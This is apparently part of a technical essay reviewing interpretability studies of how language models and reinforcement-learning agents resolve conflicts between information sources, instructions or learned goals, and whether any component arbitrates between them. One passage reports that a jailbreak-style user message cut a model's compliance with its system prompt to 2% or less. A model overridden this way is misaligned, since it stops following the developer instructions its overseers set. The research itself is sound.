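Language models often have to answer when their training conflicts with the prompt, or when two parts of the prompt conflict. Several studies have traced how models resolve these conflicts, and some describe the components involved as arbitrators. However, the conflicts are between sources of information rather than drives. A memorized fact and a false statement in the prompt both bear on the same answer, much as the Sokoban network's two routes were for the same box. Finding a gate between them would show that language models can learn this kind of mechanism, but it wouldn't be evidence of competing drives.

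### Memory against the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with wrong capitals this way, giving 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the city from the prompt 26% of the time and with the memorized capital 43% of the time. The memorized answer was more common in larger models and for countries that appeared often in the training data.

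They then looked for attention heads whose output favoured one city's logit over the other's. A "memory head" in layer 15 of 24 favoured the memorized capital, and an "in-context head" in layer 19 favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's values by a negative number raised the share of in-context answers to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and cut memorized answers to 4%. Scaling up the in-context head added only 12 percentage points to the in-context share.

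A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just removing it, so a head that made "Warsaw" more likely now makes it less likely. This could work on a head that simply carries the memory, without any gate. The head's weights fit that reading, since they mostly promote place names. On facts about other subjects, the same change made both kinds of answer less common.

Part of the effect probably also came through the text the model had already written. Yu and colleagues let the model write a full sentence and checked which city appeared in it. Scaling the head raised the number of responses that began with the prompt's wording, "The capital of" followed by the country, from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440, 92% went on to give the city from the prompt. These responses account for nearly all of the 86%, so scaling the head may have changed the opening words, which then led the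 model to copy the city. The experiment scaled one head at a time, so it can't measure an interaction.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer from the prompt (here "Google") above the true one ("Apple") 96% of the time. This ranking emerged after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention contributed more to it than the MLPs did.

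Several of the heads involved also take part in the John-and-Mary task. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 favoured the false answer, while the negative name mover L10H7 and another head, L11H10, contributed about 70% of the total push against it. All of these heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the false answer's logit rather than raising the true answer's.

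Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to 50%. These interventions are strong because Ortu and colleagues changed the attention weights after the softmax, so any weight above 0.2 ended up above 1, a value the head never produces on its own.

Ablating L10H7 and L11H10 together lowered the factual share from 4.13% to 0.65%. The main results don't include ablations of each head alone, so two of the four runs are missing. The results also don't require a gate, because a head can lower an answer's score by adding a negative amount to it.

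### Do these heads favour facts?

Two replications in 2025 reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but weakened their interpretation. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found much less specialization among its heads. Turning off the one head that strongly favoured false answers, or boosting the two that most favoured true ones, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

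About half of each answer's final logit appeared in Llama's last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues found the heads with the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to activations partway through a network. They couldn't tell whether Llama spreads the computation over more heads or the logit lens misses the important ones.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the two attention heads. Replacing the repeated sentence in GPT-2's prompts with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of factual answers from 5% to about 50% without any intervention. Boosting the two heads on these questions removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. In most of the other cases, the model gave neither answer.

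In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed that the heads selectively suppress false statements. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true. When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt instead of a false one, so that the model only had to repeat it, boosting the same heads still made the model give that answer less often. In GPT-2 small, the share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10.

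Many of the apparent successes of factual recall came on easy prompts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others.

These results count against treating the heads as an arbitration mechanism. A gate between memory and the prompt should respond to the strength of both, and boosting it shouldn't hurt performance when the two agree. The heads' behaviour also doesn't generalize well. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found one head that favoured the false answer on questions about locations and the true answer on questions about languages.

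Their results allow a rough comparison of four conditions, the original and new wording, each with and without boosted heads. The new wording made the first sentence less like the second, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table gives the number of true answers on the same 10,000 prompts.

| First sentence | Normal attention | Attention multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure as the second | 412 | 5,032 |
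| Different structure | 2,186 | 7,651 |

In percentage points, the interaction is 76.5 − 50.3 − 21.9 + 4.1, or about +8.5. In log-odds, it is about −0.7. An interaction that changes sign with the scale is removable in the sense defined earlier, so these counts are not evidence that the two factors meet at a gate.

### System instructions against user instructions

Conflicts between instructions are somewhat closer to conflicts between drives, because a model might have separate learned tendencies to obey a developer and to obey a user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 conflicts between system and user instructions. When there was no conflict, each model followed at least 94% of the instructions. When there was a conflict, the share of responses that followed the system instruction ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in another model.

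Even so, the classifier described earlier predicted which side would win from Llama's activations with 97% balanced accuracy. But a classifier can succeed by detecting the result of a conflict rather than its cause. In the robot whose two drives add, a classifier could predict every turn from the logit difference, even though no component adjusts either drive's influence.

Predictions of Llama's outcome were most accurate at layer 26 of 32, at the last token before the response. By then, the model may already be preparing its first word, which usually differs between JSON and plain prose. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that any model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere. Their three classification methods also found very different directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 between pairs. All three predicted the outcome well, so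 accuracy can't show which direction, if any, the model uses to decide.

Steering is a better test. Steering with an averaged direction at layer 12 raised compliance with the system instructions from 13.2% to 53.0%. Each of the four conflicts came in two versions, with the instructions swapped between system and user. If the vector makes the model more likely to follow whichever instruction comes from the system, compliance should rise in both versions.

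It exceeded 65% in both versions of the conflicts about bulleted or numbered lists and about opening greetings. In the conflict between JSON and plain text, it reached 85% in one version and barely moved in the other. In the conflict between past and present tense, it reached 95% in one version and again barely moved in the other. The vector may simply favour one format or one tense in those two conflicts. The evidence that steering changes which side wins is therefore good for lists and greetings but poor for format and tense, and even in the good cases the vector may not act on a gate.

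The steering tests didn't combine two interventions. The benchmark's four prompt conditions don't form a four-run test because none leaves out both instructions. The benchmark does vary the forcefulness of the system and user instructions, in 25 combinations. A jailbreak-style user message cut Llama's compliance with the system prompt to 2% or less, while a more authoritative system prompt barely changed compliance. Researchers could use these prompts to check whether a proposed gate responds to the strength of both instructions on ordinary inputs.

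### Text against images

In models that read both text and images, the two can also conflict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave such models an image and a passage that supported different answers, along with an instruction to use one of them. They report that deep attention layers determine which one the model uses.

To trace the information, researchers blocked attention between parts of the prompt in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Blocking attention from the image or passage to the instruction's tokens did much more damage than blocking it from the image or passage directly to the response. In the early layers, readings from the instruction's tokens favoured neither the image nor the passage. In the deep layers, these readings matched the final answer over 95% of the time on prompts where the model followed the instruction.

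A small set of heads in the deep layers pushed these readings toward the source named in the instruction. Zeroing the top 40, about 5% of all heads, reduced correct use of the passage by around 60 percentage points on prompts where the model had always succeeded. Amplifying the top 30 corrected up to about 60% of failures. Changing random heads had much less effect in both tests.

With 30 of the heads blocked, Qwen's score on questions about text in images stayed at about 63%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.3% to 66.9%. The model could therefore still use both kinds of information, which is some of the better evidence for selective removal.

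But here the instruction decides the conflict, as the battery level did for one of the delivery robots. The definition of arbitration requires the heads to respond to how strongly the image and the passage support their answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The heads for following text were also largely different from those for following images. Blocking only the heads common to both groups had little effect, but this is only weak evidence against a single shared arbiter because it blocked fewer heads. The main experiments blocked or amplified one group of heads at a time and didn't include a four-run test.

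In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models with images that contradict their stored knowledge. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun. Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT-7B completes "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" (78% probability). With the image, "sun" becomes more likely than "moon" (26% to 17%). Across 436 such examples, the share of answers that matched common knowledge fell to 27%.

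The heads that most favoured either the image or stored knowledge were concentrated in the final layers of LLaVA-NeXT, and Gemma3-12B showed a similar pattern. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the image gave it about 60% of their attention, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. Ortu and colleagues report steering the models by reweighting these heads. However, their method uses one setting to weaken the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and strengthen the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text, so it can't show whether the two groups' effects interact.

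### What would opposed heads look like if they only added?

The study closest to a four-run test is *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026). They asked five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about objects that weren't in the image, and the models often answered as if the objects were there. For each attention head, the researchers replaced its activation with the one from a neutral question about the same image, and measured how this changed the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the true answer. They call this path patching, although the change could reach the output by any route.

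Some heads drove the model toward the false premise, and others resisted it. Both groups were mostly in the middle and deep layers. The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total effect, but the resisting effect was concentrated in fewer heads, with the top five accounting for 27% of it, compared with 14% for the top five driving heads.

Jiang and colleagues then ablated the driving heads, the resisting heads or both, on 500 new examples. Ablating the driving heads reduced hallucination, ablating the resisting heads increased it, and ablating both gave a rate between those two. Ablating random heads changed little. This confirms that the two groups have opposite effects, but it doesn't show that either group controls the other.

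Here are three invented models in which Y is the false answer's logit minus the true answer's. In the first, driving heads add 3 to Y and resisting heads subtract 2. In the second, the resisting heads cut the driving heads' contribution from 3 to 1. In the third, the resisting heads could subtract 5, but the driving heads limit this to 2.

| Heads ablated | They only add | Resisting heads weaken driving heads | Driving heads weaken resisting heads |
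|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Resisting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −2 | +3 |

The second model predicts that ablating both groups lowers hallucination below the baseline, by as much as ablating the driving heads alone. It fits poorly, because ablating both groups in the real language models often brought hallucination close to the baseline or above it. The first and third models both predict a joint result between the two single-ablation results, so only the size of the interaction can distinguish them.

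Addition can also explain why the joint rate sometimes exceeded the baseline. In the joint ablation, Jiang and colleagues removed equal numbers of heads from the two groups. On their average figures, the effect of the top five driving heads equals about 21% of the total resisting effect (14% × 1.5), while the top five resisting heads account for 27%. Removing five of each would therefore remove slightly more resistance than drive and raise hallucination a little. This is only a rough check, because the percentages come from patching and the rates from zero ablation.

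Using equal-size subsets also means that the double run may not ablate the same heads as the two single runs, so the experiment falls short of a four-run test. The experiment measured the hallucination rate, which can show an interaction even when the effects on the logits add. Repeating the ablations with the same heads in each run and measuring the log-probability difference would fix both problems.

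The driving heads generalized better than the heads in the studies of memorized facts. Jiang and colleagues identified them with questions about absent objects, but ablating them also reduced hallucination on false premises about attributes and relations, by 3 to 32 points across all five models. The ablation also helped on a second benchmark. This shows that the heads carry a general tendency to accept a question's premise, which could be one of the inputs to a gate.

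The researchers also built their own gate, a classifier that reads the resisting heads' activations and turns off the driving heads when it detects a conflict. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this cut the hallucination rate from 44% to 26% but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about 2 points. The classifier worked about as well on the driving heads' activations, so both groups carry information about whether there is a conflict. In this system, though, it is the researchers' code that uses this information to control the driving heads.

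## What do studies of agents with competing learned goals show?

Agents trained with rewards can learn more than one goal, so they resemble a system with competing drives more closely than language models that choose between two pieces of information do.

### Cheese or corner?

Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right.

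During training, heading for the top-right corner had usually led the agent to the cheese, so it could have learned to seek the corner, the cheese, or both. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. In a few mazes, it went to neither.

Mini and colleagues focused on decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. A logistic regression predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The researchers concluded that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it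 pursues.

These statistics fit two competing drives, but they don't require a mechanism that arbitrates between them. Logistic regression only adds up the effects of the distances, on the log-odds scale. If nearby cheese strengthens a cheese drive, and that drive adds to a constant push toward the corner, the agent will switch goals in much the same way. Training also put little pressure on the network to learn to weigh the two goals, because they rarely conflicted.

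### Two vectors at one layer

To make the cheese vector, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Turner, who supervised the project, describes making the top-right vector in a similar way, from a maze with and without an open path to the corner. But the formula in the paper also leaves the cheese out of one of these two mazes. If the researchers followed it, the top-right vector would contain part of the cheese vector, so an experimenter should check how much the two overlap.

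The researchers applied both vectors at the same point, about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. They computed each vector with the agent at its starting square, then applied it wherever the agent was in the maze. The table shows the effects at decision squares.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Median probability of stepping toward the cheese falls from 0.81 to 0.03 |
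| Add the cheese vector | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | The agent becomes more likely to step toward the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost none |

Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produces both effects. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. Turner goes further and calls the effects "roughly additive".

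### Do the effects add?

Two vectors can both have their intended effects and still interact. Turner's description is in a figure caption, and the post doesn't measure the interaction.

The effects often can't add as probabilities, because both interventions push the agent the same way. Suppose the probability of stepping toward the cheese is 0.81 at baseline and 0.03 after subtracting the cheese vector, and that adding the top-right vector alone would bring it to 0.50 (an invented figure). The additive forecast is 0.03 + 0.50 − 0.81 = −0.28, which is impossible. If the effects added exactly as logits and the agent had only two options, the joint probability would be 0.007, and the interaction in probability would be about +0.29.

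Two vectors can also look additive on a map of the agent's behaviour across a maze because they act in different places. In one of Turner's mazes, the top-right vector mainly changed the agent's behaviour in the upper-right quarter. If the cheese vector mainly matters near the cheese, the agent's behaviour depends on both vectors in few squares, and the map gives little evidence about what happens where they compete.

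The network isn't linear along either vector, since adding and subtracting the same vector don't have opposite effects. In one maze, the top-right vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength, but at 20 times full strength the agent tended to move down or left. Even if the two vectors' effects add at one strength, they may not at another.

A commenter on Turner's post proposed a better test, which amounts to the four-run comparison at many doses. The experimenter would add s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector, then check whether the joint change equals the sum of the separate changes, both in the next few layers and in the output.

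This network suits a layerwise version of that test in some ways. It has no normalization layers, and its last step before the softmax is linear, so any interaction in a logit difference must come from earlier layers. However, the network has 15 logits for only five actions, so some actions have several logits. The experimenter should compare individual logits, because summing the probabilities of several logits can itself create an interaction.

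The four runs also need the same maze and the same agent position, since a different move would give the network a different picture. The test should use squares where each vector has an effect on its own. The interaction is exactly zero where the vectors enter. After that point, it can arise in eight sets of ReLUs or in a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. If A raises one activation in a patch from 0 to 2 and B does the same to its neighbour, the pooled output is 0 with neither vector, 2 with either one alone and 2 with both, so the interaction is −2 even though no goals are involved.

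After each residual block in this network, a single set of activations carries everything forward, so the experimenter can replace that set with its additive forecast and see how much of the interaction remains. Projecting an early interaction vector onto the logits wouldn't mean much, because this network, unlike a transformer, has no residual stream that runs all the way to the output.

### Does the agent see differently or want differently?

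Another commenter on Turner's post argued that the top-right vector changes what the agent perceives, not what it values. The vector comes from a maze with an open path to the corner, so adding it may make the agent act as if such a path exists. An agent that already favours moving up and right would then head for the corner without valuing it more. This would also explain why subtracting the vector does so little, because most mazes have no such path to remove.

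The evidence for this reading is good for the cheese vector. A cheese vector from one maze often works in another if the cheese is in the same position or within a couple of squares of it, but usually fails if the cheese is elsewhere. A vector that weakened a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The steered agent also often behaves as it would with no cheese in the maze, though not in every maze.

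Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with values from other mazes and checked the agent's most likely action at the decision square. This action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there.

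The top-right vector is harder to interpret. One commenter replied that information about a path might contribute to a general attraction to the corner, and that subtracting the vector should then still have an effect. The commenter suggested trying a later layer, but Turner recalled that the cheese vector hadn't worked well at other layers. One of Turner's examples seems to favour the perceptual reading. A top-right vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so the vector may have marked a position in the picture rather than a desire for the maze's own top-right corner.

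A perceptual edit can still be useful in a four-run test. Moving the delivery robot's charger changes both what the robot sees and how strongly it is driven to charge. But two edits to the agent's representation of the maze could interact while the network is still computing where things are, before any drives compete.

Later experiments on the same network tested where in the maze cheese affects the agent. In a maze with no walls and no cheese, the agent favoured the top right only near the edges and corners. Adding cheese changed the agent's behaviour near the cheese but had little effect far away. Yet simple classifiers could detect the cheese from the activations in most layers, even when the agent was far from it. The cheese's effect on the later layers grew as the agent approached it.

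So the network has information about distant cheese that barely affects its behaviour. A gate could explain this, but distance would control it, much as battery level controls the switch in one version of the robot. To provide evidence of arbitration, an experimenter would have to keep the distance fixed, strengthen the corner drive, and show that the cheese then has less influence. The classifiers also don't show that the network uses the information they detect, and the network saw nothing like a maze without walls in training.

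A better pair of interventions would strengthen both goals at a square where they conflict. Adding the cheese vector won't do this, but raising an activation in a cheese-tracking channel might. Adding a fixed amount to that activation would be better than overwriting it, because the top-right vector may change the same activation.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has one task, but its internal competition is much easier to see. It runs its three recurrent convolutional layers three times for every move, and each run is called a tick. The network also keeps its hidden activations from one move to the next, so a plan can develop over several moves.

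The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 hidden channels as path channels, which store planned moves. To test the labels, they erased the values that groups of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from its current observation. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take an alternative action chosen by the researchers 86% of the time.

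The network starts a plan by activating a few squares near the boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then extend the plan one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target. Some kernels extend it in a straight line, and weaker ones pass the activity to a channel for another direction, so plans tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels carry these back along the path. This erases a dead-end route and lets another develop. The researchers tested this on cases where a plan had weakened sharply next to a square with a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 49% for channels that store imminent ones.

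### Two routes for one box

The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, where the box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The "down" and "right" activations on the box's square start out about equal, and the extension kernels lengthen both plans until "down" wins during the agent's second step.

Each direction suppresses its rivals and strengthens itself, and "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. A fixed bias in the weights therefore breaks the tie, not a difference in how good the routes are.

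Another part of the network contains a gate in the strict sense, where one plan's strength controls how much of another plan passes during ordinary play. Suppose one box has to move right through a square now, and another has to move down through the same square later. A long-term channel holds the later move. While the "right" plan is active, it pushes a sigmoid toward zero, and the network multiplies the signal for the short-term "down" channel by that sigmoid. Once the first box has moved, the sigmoid rises and the "down" plan gets through. But this gate puts two compatible moves in order rather than settling a conflict.

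The competitive weights appeared after about 19 million of the network's 2 billion training steps and then grew stronger. Most of the separately trained networks had the same pattern, although the connections between directions were sometimes just weaker than the self-connections rather than negative. A weak positive connection wouldn't suppress a rival plan, so the weights alone don't show that every network settles these conflicts in the same way.

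### What makes a plan strong?

Another experiment suggests that the network often chooses the plan that connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished plans for a box, one with a route of 13 squares and the other with a route of 7. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, because that plan's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer plan was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter route.

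The network normally takes short routes because their plans connect sooner. Its reward included a small penalty for every step, but the path activations don't represent that penalty.

This makes it hard to extend the result to drives. If a plan's strength depends only on how soon the plan connects, and not on the drive behind it, a minor goal nearby could beat an important one far away. An experimenter could train a similar network to pursue two kinds of object, then change how much one kind matters without moving anything. If the result extends to drives, the plans for that kind should become stronger before the competition begins, and the competitive weights should then help determine which object the agent pursues.

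The existing network may already contain a closer example. Its levels have four boxes, and it sometimes pushes one partway, switches to another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. These choices still serve one task, but they are between targets, not just routes.

A four-run test could use intervention A to strengthen the "down" plan and intervention B to strengthen the "right" plan, both on the box's square. Because the network reuses its layers, the experimenter would have to identify the layer, tick and step where the interaction first appears. The interaction could also persist in the hidden activations, so the experimenter would have to replace all of them, not just one layer's output, with their additive forecasts.

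Here is how the two networks do on the criteria for arbitration:

| Criterion | Maze agent | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Begins before the output stage | Unknown | Yes, plans suppress each other in the hidden layers |
| Responds to the drives | No gate identified | Responds to competing plans, not known drives |
| Selective removal | No gate to remove | Cutting the competitive weights leaves both plans active, in one level |
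| Setting the gate changes the winner | No gate to set | Changing the plans' head start does, which isn't the same |
| Works on ordinary inputs | Unknown | The competition occurs without any edits |
| Generalizes | Some vectors work in other mazes | Most other networks have similar weights |
| The weights explain it | No account yet | Yes, for routes |

The maze agent is more likely to have two drives, and the evidence for a selection mechanism is much stronger in the Sokoban network, but neither network shows both.

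### Agents trained on two goals in turn

More recent work makes it easier to tell which goals an agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained many of the agents a second time with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each.

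The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object one score per agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

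Their model of these preferences has no arbitration. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and when the agent reaches one of the two objects, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

value of A − value of B.

If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 3. The model predicted the agents' behaviour better than a version with interactions between features, although that version also left out some effects of training on one feature and valuing another.

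Simple addition can therefore explain much of how these agents choose between objects, but this is only weak evidence against arbitration. The 89.7% figure measures only whether predictions pick the right object, regardless of the size of the preference. If a mechanism suppressed weaker goals so that A beat C by 5 instead of 3, the prediction would still count as correct.

Brown and Young studied only behaviour, with one type of network and one training run for each agent. But their agents would suit a four-run test, because the experimenter knows which goals each agent learned and in what order. In training, only one object at a time earned a reward, so the agents never had to weigh two rewarded goals. An experimenter could add a third stage in which both objects earn rewards of varying size, then repeat the four-run test to see whether a new interaction appears.
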